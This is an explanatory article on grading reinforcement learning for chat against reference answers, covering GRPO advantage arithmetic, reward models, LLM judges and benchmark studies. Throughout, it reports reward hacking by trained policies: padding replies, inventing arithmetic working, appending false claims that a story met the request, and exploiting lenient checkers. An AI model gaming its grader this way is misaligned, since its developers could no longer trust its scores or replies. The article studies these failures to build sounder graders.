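# Grading against reference answers in reinforcement learning for open-ended dialogue

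## Reinforcement learning with a grader, and what a reference answer adds

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Such a model only continues documents, so developers train it further to answer people, in stages called post-training. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about ten thousand example replies, token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then compared replies to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned from their choices to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. In the last stage, the chat model wrote new replies, the second model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model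 to make high-scoring replies more likely.

That last stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on replies it wrote itself, whereas SFT gives it one reply to copy. Reinforcement learning can push the model away from bad replies as well as toward good ones. It also depends heavily on the grader, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards.

A grader can read each reply alone or alongside a reference answer. A reference answer, or reference for short, is another reply to the same prompt that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand.

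### One training step

Suppose someone writes to a chat model, "I failed my driving test again. I feel so stupid." In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each reply it samples is a rollout. The policy picks its tokens partly at random, so it can produce four different rollouts for the same message. The grader gives each whole rollout a single number, the reward. Say the rewards are 2, 4, 4 and 6.

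The next step turns rewards into advantages, which set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each rollout. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each rollout with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. The mean of the four rewards is 4 and their standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that every token of the fourth rollout becomes a little more likely after this message, and every token of the first a little less likely. The two rollouts with zero advantage have no effect. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. The cycle then repeats with new prompts, often thousands of times.

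Only differences within the group affect the update, so rewards of 12, 14, 14 and 16 would have produced the same one. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's token probabilities move further from those of a frozen copy, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. According to Lambert, many recent runs that train mathematical reasoning omit it.

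The frozen copy is confusingly called the reference model, though it has nothing to do with the reference answer. The reference model is a network that supplies probabilities for the KL penalty, while a reference answer is a piece of text used in the reward function. Both appear in the formulas of *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Usage in the literature is also loose. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro its "reference model" because Gemini wrote its reference answers.

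Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the reinforcement learning loop by training the model directly on pairs of replies, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. DPO needs no grader during training, but a grader may have labeled the pairs beforehand, so a reference answer can still matter.

### Two kinds of grader

The second model in the InstructGPT recipe was a scalar reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of replies, on the assumption that the difference between their scores determines the odds that people prefer one to the other. If one reply scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that people would choose it about 73% of the time.

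A large language model (LLM) judge is a language model that reads one reply, or two side by side, and writes a verdict. Some developers prompt an existing model to do this, while others train one for the job and call it a generative reward model. GRPO requires a numerical reward, and one common method of converting the verdict is to use the probability that the judge assigns to the token naming its preference. *RRC* (2026) uses this method as its main baseline for training on open-ended chat.

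Graders of both kinds normally work without a reference answer, which is called reference-free grading. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a key difference between training for chat and training for mathematics, where the grader checks each answer against a known solution.

### Replies that grow longer

Reward hacking happens when the policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that the gap between reward and quality arises because a grader reduces the many things people want from a reply, such as truth, tone and relevance, to one score. Very different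 replies can then get the same score, and training drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce.

The most common form of reward hacking is making answers longer. Human raters find complicated answers hard to assess, so they tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices also favors long answers, and the policy then learns to pad its answers to get a higher reward.

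Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent progress comes from longer replies. They trained models on several kinds of data with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230 on a question-answering set, and from 59 to 94 on a set of multi-turn conversations. When they compared replies of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on the question-answering set, compared with 27% on the conversations.

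Next they dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of simulated human raters, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting policy to its starting point 56% of the time on the question set, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. In conversation, the panel preferred the length-only policy slightly more often, 64% of the time compared with 63%.

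The simulated raters do not seem to have been simply counting words. When the experimenters picked the longest of eight replies from the starting model, the raters were close to indifferent (48% and 52%). Training on length evidently changed something besides length, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy toward fuller descriptions and away from repetition. A longer reply can also just be more informative. These doubts don't change the result that matters for graders, which is that a reward model learned from thousands of human judgments barely outperformed a reward based only on length.

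Length inflation persists with newer graders. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote 30% longer outputs than models that got part of their reward from fixed rules. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats it as a problem in training both on preferences and on checkable answers.

A hack can take hold only if the policy produces the flawed reply at least occasionally and the grader rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) bases its account of hacking on these two conditions. The standard measure of the second is the false-positive rate, the share of bad or wrong replies that a grader accepts. Giving the grader a reference answer mainly affects this second condition, since it may lower the false-positive rate but doesn't stop the policy from producing a bad reply in the first place.

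### An answer key, and a friend who failed a test

If a model is asked for 17 times 24, the reference answer is 408. A short program can find the final number in the rollout and return a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The program checks only that number, so the working can use any method and be any length. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

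Even here, the check covers only the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy that guesses 408 and invents the working earns the same reward as one that multiplied correctly. Some answers also have too many equivalent forms for a simple program to match, so developers ask an LLM judge whether the rollout agrees with the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues found that several such judges would accept strings containing no answer.

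A reply to the message about the driving test has no final line to extract. A good reply might offer sympathy, make a gentle joke or ask what went wrong, and which is best depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a reply that an outgoing user finds natural and a reserved user finds intrusive. A person can still write a good reference answer, but a rollout that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong, whereas any number other than 408 is. So the reference can't serve as an answer key, and researchers have had to find other uses for it.

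### Four uses of a reference

An invented reference answer to the driving-test message reads: "Oh no, I'm sorry. Failing again really stings, and it doesn't make you stupid. Do you want to tell me what happened?" The policy might produce two rollouts for the same message. One is warm: "That's rotten luck, and you're not stupid. Plenty of careful drivers needed three goes. How are you holding up?" The other opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then gives seven tips for passing a driving test.

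A similarity reward scores a rollout by how closely it resembles the reference. The crudest version uses BLEU, a measure devised for machine translation, to count the short runs of words the two share. The warm rollout scores poorly because it makes nearly the same moves in different words. Jiang and colleagues try to be more selective by having a language model pick out the key points of the reference and a few keywords for each point. Together, the keywords make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program checks whether those keywords appear in the rollout and in what order, and other small programs check style, such as length and formatting. For the driving-test reference, the keywords might be "stings", "stupid" and "what happened". The style checks would probably catch the seven tips, but the warm rollout would still lose credit for asking "How are you holding up?"

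An LLM judge can also assess resemblance to a reference. With RefMatch, one of the prompts that Shi and colleagues tested, the judge chooses whichever of two outputs is closer to the reference in meaning and style. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the judge during the run. The judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's own, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its reply being a reference. This judge scores the warm rollout without seeing the reference reply, using only what it has learned about how references generally read.

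A second way to use the reference is to give a comparison reward, which the rollout earns by beating the reference. Zhang and colleagues trained a companion chatbot this way. Their judge compares the rollout with the reference as responses to the same conversation, and the rollout earns 1 if the judge finds it better and 0 otherwise. The warm rollout gets 1 if the judge finds it more empathetic than "Failing again really stings". Resembling the reference earns nothing in itself, and a word-for-word copy should get 0. The difficulty depends on how good the reference is, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked references of middling quality, which their pipeline had rated 3 out of 5.

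The reference can instead be shown to the judge as an aid. In RefEval, the main prompt of this kind from Shi and colleagues, the judge sees two candidate replies and a reference described as effective and factually correct, then decides which candidate follows the instruction better. The warm rollout only has to beat the seven tips, so it can win even if it is worse than the reference. The prompt also instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it. The instruction about extra material counts against the seven tips, and in principle also against the harmless remark about careful drivers.

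The fourth use needs no judge. The policy first writes out some reasoning, perhaps a note that this person wants comfort more than advice. The training program then computes the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes "Oh no, I'm sorry" and the rest more probable gets a higher reward, called a log-probability reward. SFT also raises the probability of a reference, but it trains the policy directly on that text, whereas this reward reinforces the reasoning that precedes it. Jiang and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, RLPR and VeriFree, and object that the experiments with those methods covered only short answers of around ten words. A consoling message is longer, and a policy that can write a good one could still assign a low probability to the reference's particular wording.

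In one variant, the judge grades with a rubric instead of the reference. A rubric is a list of written criteria that the judge checks one by one, and a language model can draft it from a reference answer before training starts. Lambert reprints a prompt for drafting such rubrics on science questions. Under this prompt, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable ones and negative weights for common pitfalls. The prompt also includes a warning that the reference is "not necessarily exhaustive". In the driving test example, a response might gain 5 points for acknowledging the disappointment and lose 2 for unrequested advice. The warm rollout would then score well even though it shares few words with the reference.

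These uses give GRPO different kinds of reward, from a binary 0 or 1 to a finely graded probability, so they lead to different advantages even when they rank the rollouts the same way.

### Why a reference might help, and why it might not

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge that sees only the reply measures plausibility rather than correctness, and that training then leads to replies that are plausible but wrong. A reference gives the judge something to compare the reply with that the policy didn't write. Shi and colleagues hope that judges with references can act as "soft verifiers" for chat, doing roughly what an answer key does for arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues state that rewards computed from a reference greatly reduce reward hacking.

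However, policies learned to exploit some of the judges that Lyu and colleagues studied, even though those judges had the correct answer to compare with and the task was mathematics, where a reference should help most. Each way of using a reference also has its own weakness. A similarity reward can go to a poor reply that contains the right keywords. A judge that favors longer replies may still do so when it compares a rollout with a reference, in which case the policy wins by writing more than the reference did.

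So the first question is whether a reference answer makes the reward harder to exploit after a policy has trained against that reward for many steps. This is a tougher test than whether the reference makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of replies. The second question is whether any such protection extends to conversation, where the reference is only one of the things a kind and sensible person might have said.

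## The arithmetic of rewards computed against a reference

Suppose the grader is a scalar reward model and every prompt comes with a reference answer. The obvious way to use the reference, scoring it with the same model and subtracting its score from each rollout's, has no effect on the training signal under GRPO. The subtraction does change the raw rewards. A rollout that scores 10 earns 1 when the reference scores 9 and 8 when the reference scores 2.

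### Why subtraction cancels

Let $s_i$ be the score of rollout $i$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the score of the reference. All the rollouts in a group share one reference, so each of them loses the same amount, and GRPO ignores a shift common to the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - s_{\text{ref}}) - (\text{mean}(s) - s_{\text{ref}})}{\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The reference cancels out. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that any constant cancels out in the same way when the rewards are 0 and 1.

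Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a case from their own code, which used GRPO to train judges that compare two stories. A judge earned 1 point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus point if most of its verdicts were correct in both orders of presentation. But within any one group, either every correct verdict earned the bonus or none did. The rewards were therefore either 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GRPO turns both pairs into practically identical advantages, so the bonus had almost no effect on training.

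There are ways around the cancellation. If a developer adds a second reward, say for style, the scale of the first matters again, though subtracting a constant from it still has no effect. A developer can also put the reference into the group as an extra member, as *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) does when training models to write. A high-scoring reference then raises the group mean, which lowers the advantage of every rollout. PPO, the older algorithm, doesn't use a group mean. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and subtracting a baseline from the reward can at least make the updates less noisy.

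### Bending the scale

To affect GRPO, a reference has to change the gaps between rollouts unequally. One way is to turn each margin into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$r_i = \sigma(s_i - s_{\text{ref}})$$

Reward models use this same function to convert a difference in scores into a prediction about people's choices, so $r_i$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that someone would prefer the rollout to the reference. A cruder comparison reward is 1 if the rollout outscores the reference and 0 otherwise.

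In this invented example, four rollouts in a group score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the reference scores 2.5. The fourth rollout scores 10 only because it is padded and the reward model overrates padding. The advantages below are calculated from these scores with the GRPO formula.

| Reward | First rollout (score 1) | Second (2) | Third (3) | Padded (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
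| Score minus reference | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| Probability of beating the reference | −1.19 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| 1 for beating the reference, else 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The padded reply's advantage falls from 1.70 with raw scores to 1.49 with the probability reward and 1.00 with the binary reward. The change in the third reply is more important. It is the best honest reply of the four, yet training on raw scores makes it less likely because the padded reply's 10 raises the group mean to 4. The probability reward limits the padded reply to just below 1, which lowers the mean to 0.55, below the third reply's 0.62. The binary reward reinforces the third reply as much as the padded one.

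The drawback of the binary reward is that it discards information about how far a rollout missed the reference. The second rollout missed by half a point and the first by 1.5 points, but training discourages both equally.

### A flaw in the scorer stays a flaw

The sigmoid always rises, so a reply with a higher score always has a higher probability of beating the reference. A reference changes how far apart the replies' rewards are but can't reverse their order. The padded reply comes first or ties for first in every row of the table. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make the general point that if an exploit gets a higher reward than an honest reply in the same group, GRPO gives it the higher advantage, whatever single-number reward the developer uses.

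GRPO also undoes some of the squashing. Imagine the same prompt later in training, when the policy pads everything and the four scores are 7, 8, 9 and 10. The probabilities of beating the reference now all lie between 0.989 and 0.999, and differences that small ought to be harmless. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.004, and the advantages come out at −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The most padded reply still gets the strongest push. (GRPO code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, but that matters only when the spread is about as small as the constant.)

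If the reward is binary instead, all four rollouts beat the reference and get the same reward, so all four advantages are zero. The reward no longer pushes the policy to pad its answers, but nothing reverses the existing padding, and the policy no longer learns anything else from that prompt.

GRPO also leaves less for a reference to fix, because dividing by the standard deviation already limits outliers. In a group of four, no rollout's advantage can exceed $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. If the padded reply scored 20 instead of 10, its advantage would rise only from 1.70 to 1.72.

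This suggests that a comparison reward from a flawed scorer should slow reward hacking without preventing it, and Zhang and colleagues did see a delay when they trained their companion chatbot. How much it slows hacking will depend on how often honest replies also beat the reference. Binary rewards don't guarantee protection either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment that used GRPO to train a model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This took 320 sampled responses per run, but hacked answers already made up 56% of the model's output before training, so there were many to reinforce.

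### What reward-shaping experiments found

Researchers had been computing rewards relative to a reference for some time before GRPO became common for chat, mostly with PPO and mostly under the name "reward shaping". They usually generated the reference answers with the policy's starting model, which also served as the "reference model" in the KL penalty.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simply subtracted a reference score from each rollout's score. This reference was the average score of several replies sampled from the starting model for the same prompt. On four kinds of prompt, they compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary PPO, using GPT-4's verdict where it was consistent and human raters otherwise. Their model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points.

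The paper also proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward shrinks on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. The proof assumes that the reward model's mistakes are noise, independent between the rollout and the baseline reply. Reward hacking violates this assumption, because training selects replies that the reward model gets wrong.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also used PPO, but found in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that subtraction alone had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the gain Shen and colleagues reported. Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best, so any gain has to come from steadier training. Perhaps training was less steady to begin with in Shen and colleagues' PPO setup, so subtraction helped more.

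Wang, Nagpal and colleagues succeeded by subtracting the reference's score from the reply's and taking the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference. This is unrelated to the log-probability reward. They define a good reply as one that people would prefer to the reference, and from that they derive the logarithm as the right reward for a policy that should produce good replies while staying close to its starting point. The reward rises almost in step with the reply's score below the reference and soon flattens out above it.

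They illustrate the difference with two replies, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference and one with a 99.9% chance. Few people could tell the two apart if the reference is decent. With raw scores and a KL penalty of standard strength, training makes the second reply about ten times more likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward, it makes the second reply only about 1% more likely relative to the first. In the worked example above, the logarithm gives the padded reply an advantage of 1.25 and the third reply 0.50, so it restrains the padding more than the plain probability does.

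The transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to a larger reward model and a prompted judge built on Google's PaLM 2. It also reduced two shortcuts that appeared with raw scores. Models trained for helpfulness had drifted toward formatting their replies as lists, and models trained for harmlessness kept telling people to see a therapist, a doctor or a lawyer. Applying the logarithm with a fixed threshold of zero instead of a reference made results worse than the raw reward. The score of a Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind trained on pairs, has no natural zero, so a threshold is meaningful only if it comes from an actual reply to the same prompt. The best argument for using a reference here seems to be that it sets a standard for "good enough" on each prompt.

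Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the plain probability from the worked example as the reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and compared it with its starting point on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, correcting for length. The policy trained on raw scores collapsed and won 0.1% of comparisons, while the one trained on the probability reward won 70.8%. One reference per prompt worked about as well as ten.

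Some of the hacks in the raw-score runs were familiar, long-winded answers. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a policy wrote at length about beaches and snorkeling but never compared the prices.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates the benefit of the reference, because the baseline collapsed completely. A stronger KL penalty also reduced the hacking, and a method that uses no reference, but rescales each reward between the lowest and highest seen so far, had a win rate of 67.0%. Most of the benefit after one pass through the data therefore came from keeping the reward within bounds. The benefit of the reference was clearer in the second pass, when the rescaling method's win rate declined and that of the probability reward held steady. The log-sigmoid of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues reached only 47.6% in this comparison, perhaps partly because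 it has an upper bound but no lower bound.

The effect was much smaller when Fu and colleagues used GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on raw scores lowered the win rate from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward kept rising. The probability reward led to a milder divergence, with the win rate ending near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, neither reward led to lasting hacking, and raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. They attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, since large rewards do harm mainly by destabilizing the critic. GRPO also limits outliers and rescales small differences, which would reduce the effect too.

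In their measurements, the reward model's probabilities matched an outside judge's win rates fairly well up to about 0.8, and poorly above that. In the worked example, the third reply gets 0.62, but the padded reply gets 0.999, which is in the range where the probability is a poor guide to the win rate.

### When the judge reads both replies together

So far the scorer has graded the rollout and the reference separately, with the reference serving only as a threshold. An LLM judge can instead compare them side by side. There may then be no separate reference score to subtract, so the cancellation argument would not apply. The same rollout can look thorough beside one reference and bloated beside another. A judge comparing a padded rollout with a short reply that makes the same points might detect padding it would have missed in isolation. A joint judge could therefore rank the third reply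 above the padded one, which no threshold can do.

Joint verdicts don't have to form a ranking. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of three scores can represent that. Umer and colleagues use a preference model that can represent such loops. In its simplest form, the model places each reply on a circle, and one reply beats another if it is less than half a turn ahead. Three evenly spaced replies then beat each other in a loop. The full model uses three such circles, which they found to correspond roughly to different aspects of quality, and GRPO-style training computes an advantage on each circle and adds them up. A Llama 3 8B model trained this way won 56.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. The gain comes from separating the aspects of quality, so that padding that helps a reply on one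 circle can hurt it on the others. The method compares each reply with other rollouts in its group, not with a prepared reference.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a creative-writing judge that reads two replies together, writes a critique and scores each reply from 0 to 10. The scores apply only to that pair. One rollout, picked at random from the group, serves as a temporary reference for the others. Each of the others gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, and this number is the advantage, without any averaging or division. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also compares rollouts with a randomly chosen one when training a story-writing model with GRPO.

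Jia and colleagues report that their policy resisted reward hacking better than one trained with GRPO on a scalar reward model. Policies trained on scalar rewards tended to append long explanations of how well the story met the user's request, even when it didn't. The experiment changed both the judge and the algorithm, so we can't tell from it how much the joint reading contributed.

A policy can still learn to exploit a joint judge's errors. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with judges that read two stories together, using an online version of DPO in which the policy keeps producing new pairs for the judge to compare. They tracked quality with a larger model trained on Reddit votes. With one judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's Elo rating (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess) peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned first were more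 accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the policy reached a higher peak with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning. Accuracy on fixed pairs therefore did not show which judge would be better for training. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference.

### How strong the reference should be

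With a binary reward, a group teaches nothing if every rollout wins or every rollout loses. Let $p$ be the chance that a rollout beats the reference, and $G$ the number of rollouts in the group. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a "silent" group as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight responses produces no update if all eight win or all eight lose against the reference. This happens in less than 1% of groups when the policy beats the reference half the time, in 43% at a 90% win rate, and in 92% at a 99% win rate. Win rates of 10% and 1% give the same percentages as 90% and 99%. Among groups with both outcomes, the update is largest when wins and losses split evenly, because its size is proportional to the standard deviation of the zeros and ones.

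The standard remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups whose replies all win or all lose and sample extra prompts to replace them. This keeps the batches full but takes more computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number of replies needed to get at least one win and one loss on a prompt. For a win rate of $p$, this is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 replies at 50%, about 10 at 90% and about 100 at 99%.

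A probability reward rarely produces exact ties, so it avoids the silence. The strength of the reference still matters a great deal. Here is the worked example again, with the same four scores and three different references:

| Score of the reference | Third reply, probability | Padded reply, probability | Third reply, binary | Padded reply, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
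| 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −0.57 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

With the strongest reference, the padded reply does better than it did with raw scores, because only it scores above the reference. A developer who chooses the best references available may therefore end up giving the whole reward to whichever rollout exploits the scorer, so better references may not always make rewards safer. This assumes that the exploit scores above every honest reply, which won't always be true, and a joint judge might not score the exploit so highly.

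Some experimental evidence supports avoiding the strongest references. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long articles, using a joint judge that gave 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model started at 83.7 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Training against references it had written itself raised its score to 86.8, and training against references from Qwen-Plus, a stronger model, raised it to 87.0. With the best reference available for each prompt, it finished at 82.5, below where it started. Lei and colleagues attribute this to wins being too rare early in training. They trained mainly with PPO, so the formula for silent groups doesn't apply exactly, but a policy that always loses has little to learn from under PPO too.

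In the same experiments, training with a judge that graded each article without a reference got the model to only 84.5. So a reference of suitable strength clearly helped on this benchmark, which used a different model as its judge from the one that gave the rewards.

A reference that suits the policy at the start of training will become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues discarded in advance the prompts on which the policy already reliably beat the reference. Lei and colleagues sorted several references for each prompt from weakest to strongest and moved to the next one whenever the policy won. This schedule raised the average score on three writing benchmarks to 84.5, from 83.4 without one.

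Jia and colleagues draw the reference from the policy's own rollouts, which keeps it evenly matched with the replies being graded and requires no preparation. But if the policy starts padding its replies, the references become padded too, and the judge has no concise reply to compare them with. A reference that someone else wrote beforehand does not change during training.

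## Tests of whether references make judges more accurate

An LLM judge may rank replies better when it has a reference, and researchers can test this without training a model. They give the judge replies that people have already rated and count how often it agrees with those ratings, with and without a reference.

### Eleven judges and 1,385 pairs

In the broadest test, Shi and colleagues had each of 11 openly available models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, pick the better reply in 1,385 pairs where people had already chosen a winner. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the people agree, so guessing would score 50%. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because some models tend to pick a reply because of its position. GPT-4o, which is more capable than any of the 11, wrote the references.

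The pairs came from five datasets. Two were from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, with 100 ordinary pairs in one and 319 adversarial pairs in the other. In each adversarial pair, the worse reply departs from the instruction but has, for example, a more engaging tone or better formatting. InstruSum supplied 411 pairs of summaries written to specific instructions, and MT-Bench supplied 200 pairs of replies in multi-turn conversations. The remaining 355 pairs came from *HREF* (2024), a benchmark with human-written references, and covered tasks such as classification, extraction and rewriting.

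The judges averaged 79.1% with RefEval, the prompt that presents the reference as a successful reply and explains how to use it. They averaged 73.7% with Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt, which is close to RefEval with the reference taken out. So the reference and the instructions for using it added 5.4 points. The judges averaged 72.3% with LLMBar's basic prompt, which also has no reference, but part of the larger gap between that prompt and RefEval comes from RefEval's better wording.

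The reference did little without instructions for using it. An LLMBar prompt that has the judge write its own reference before choosing scored 73.3%, and replacing that reference with GPT-4o's raised accuracy only to 74.0%. Adding a reference to the prompt from *HREF* raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8%. Shi and colleagues think such prompts leave the reference as background beside a list of general criteria, so the judge has no particular reason to consult it. RefEval gives the judge specific comparisons to make. More instructions don't always help, since adding LLMBar's rules to RefEval lowered its average accuracy to 75.2%.

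RefMatch, which has the judge pick the reply more similar to the reference, scored 77.7%, close to RefEval. The gap widened when GPT-4o judged using its own references, with RefEval at 87.6%, the matching reference-free prompt at 86.8% and RefMatch at 84.6%. Similarity to the reference seems to be a decent substitute for a weak judge's own judgment. A strong judge can often tell when the less similar reply is better, but RefMatch makes it choose the more similar one.

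Shi and colleagues also tested judges that rate one reply at a time from 1 to 5. A reference raised the 11 judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests why judges need help with single ratings. It tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most replies look strong in isolation. The ratings also changed from one run to the next. Both faults cause problems for GRPO, which gets no training signal from ties and magnifies small differences.

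### Questions the judge can't answer

Weak judges gained the most from references. Switching from the better reference-free prompt to RefEval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The obvious explanation is that a reference supplies knowledge the judge lacks, which would also explain why GPT-4o gained so little from its own references.

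Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested that explanation by recording whether each judge could answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge agrees with the annotators no more than chance would predict and 1 when it always agrees. These are GPT-4o's results when it had to pick the correct response from a pair:

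| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had failed itself, a human reference raised its agreement from poor to good. Using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered agreement below the level with no reference. The human reference helped more when GPT-4o graded one response at a time, raising kappa on the failed questions from 0.16 to 0.81.

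Some of this agreement arises because the annotators had the same reference as the judge, and their guidelines told them to grade as if it were correct. That is reasonable for a question about lease accounting with a single right answer. It would be a serious flaw in a study of consoling messages, because people who have just read one good reply may mark down others for being different.

Judges without a reference also tend to accept bad replies, which is the kind of error that matters for reward hacking. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. The 85% is an extreme, so it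 doesn't show how often verdicts usually change.

In specialized fields, a judge may be close to useless without reference answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. About a fifth of the answers were correct. Judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't separate these from the rest unless they had the reference answers. Passages from the scientific literature couldn't replace the references, since many of the questions concerned figures computed across large numbers of papers.

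A reference can also remove a judge's bias toward elaborate answers, which rewards padding. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge, Kev-4B, on pairs of answers from a benchmark called RM-Bench. Kev-4B lost 26 points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Scoring each answer separately roughly halved the loss, and grading against a reference eliminated it. This is the most encouraging result here on length, but it may not carry over to chat, because the judge only had to check whether a final answer matched the reference and no longer had to assess style.

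### Wrong and mediocre references

Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that come with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. To measure how wrong references affect judges, they edited correct references to make the answer wrong while keeping the style the same. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one, 0.21 with an edited one, and 0.50 with one from an unrelated question. With GPT-4o's own answers as references, once people had confirmed they were correct, kappa was 0.61, so most of the benefit comes from the reference being correct, whoever wrote it.

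With the edited references, the judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses. A developer who tracked only the false-positive rate would not notice that the policy was losing reward on correct responses.

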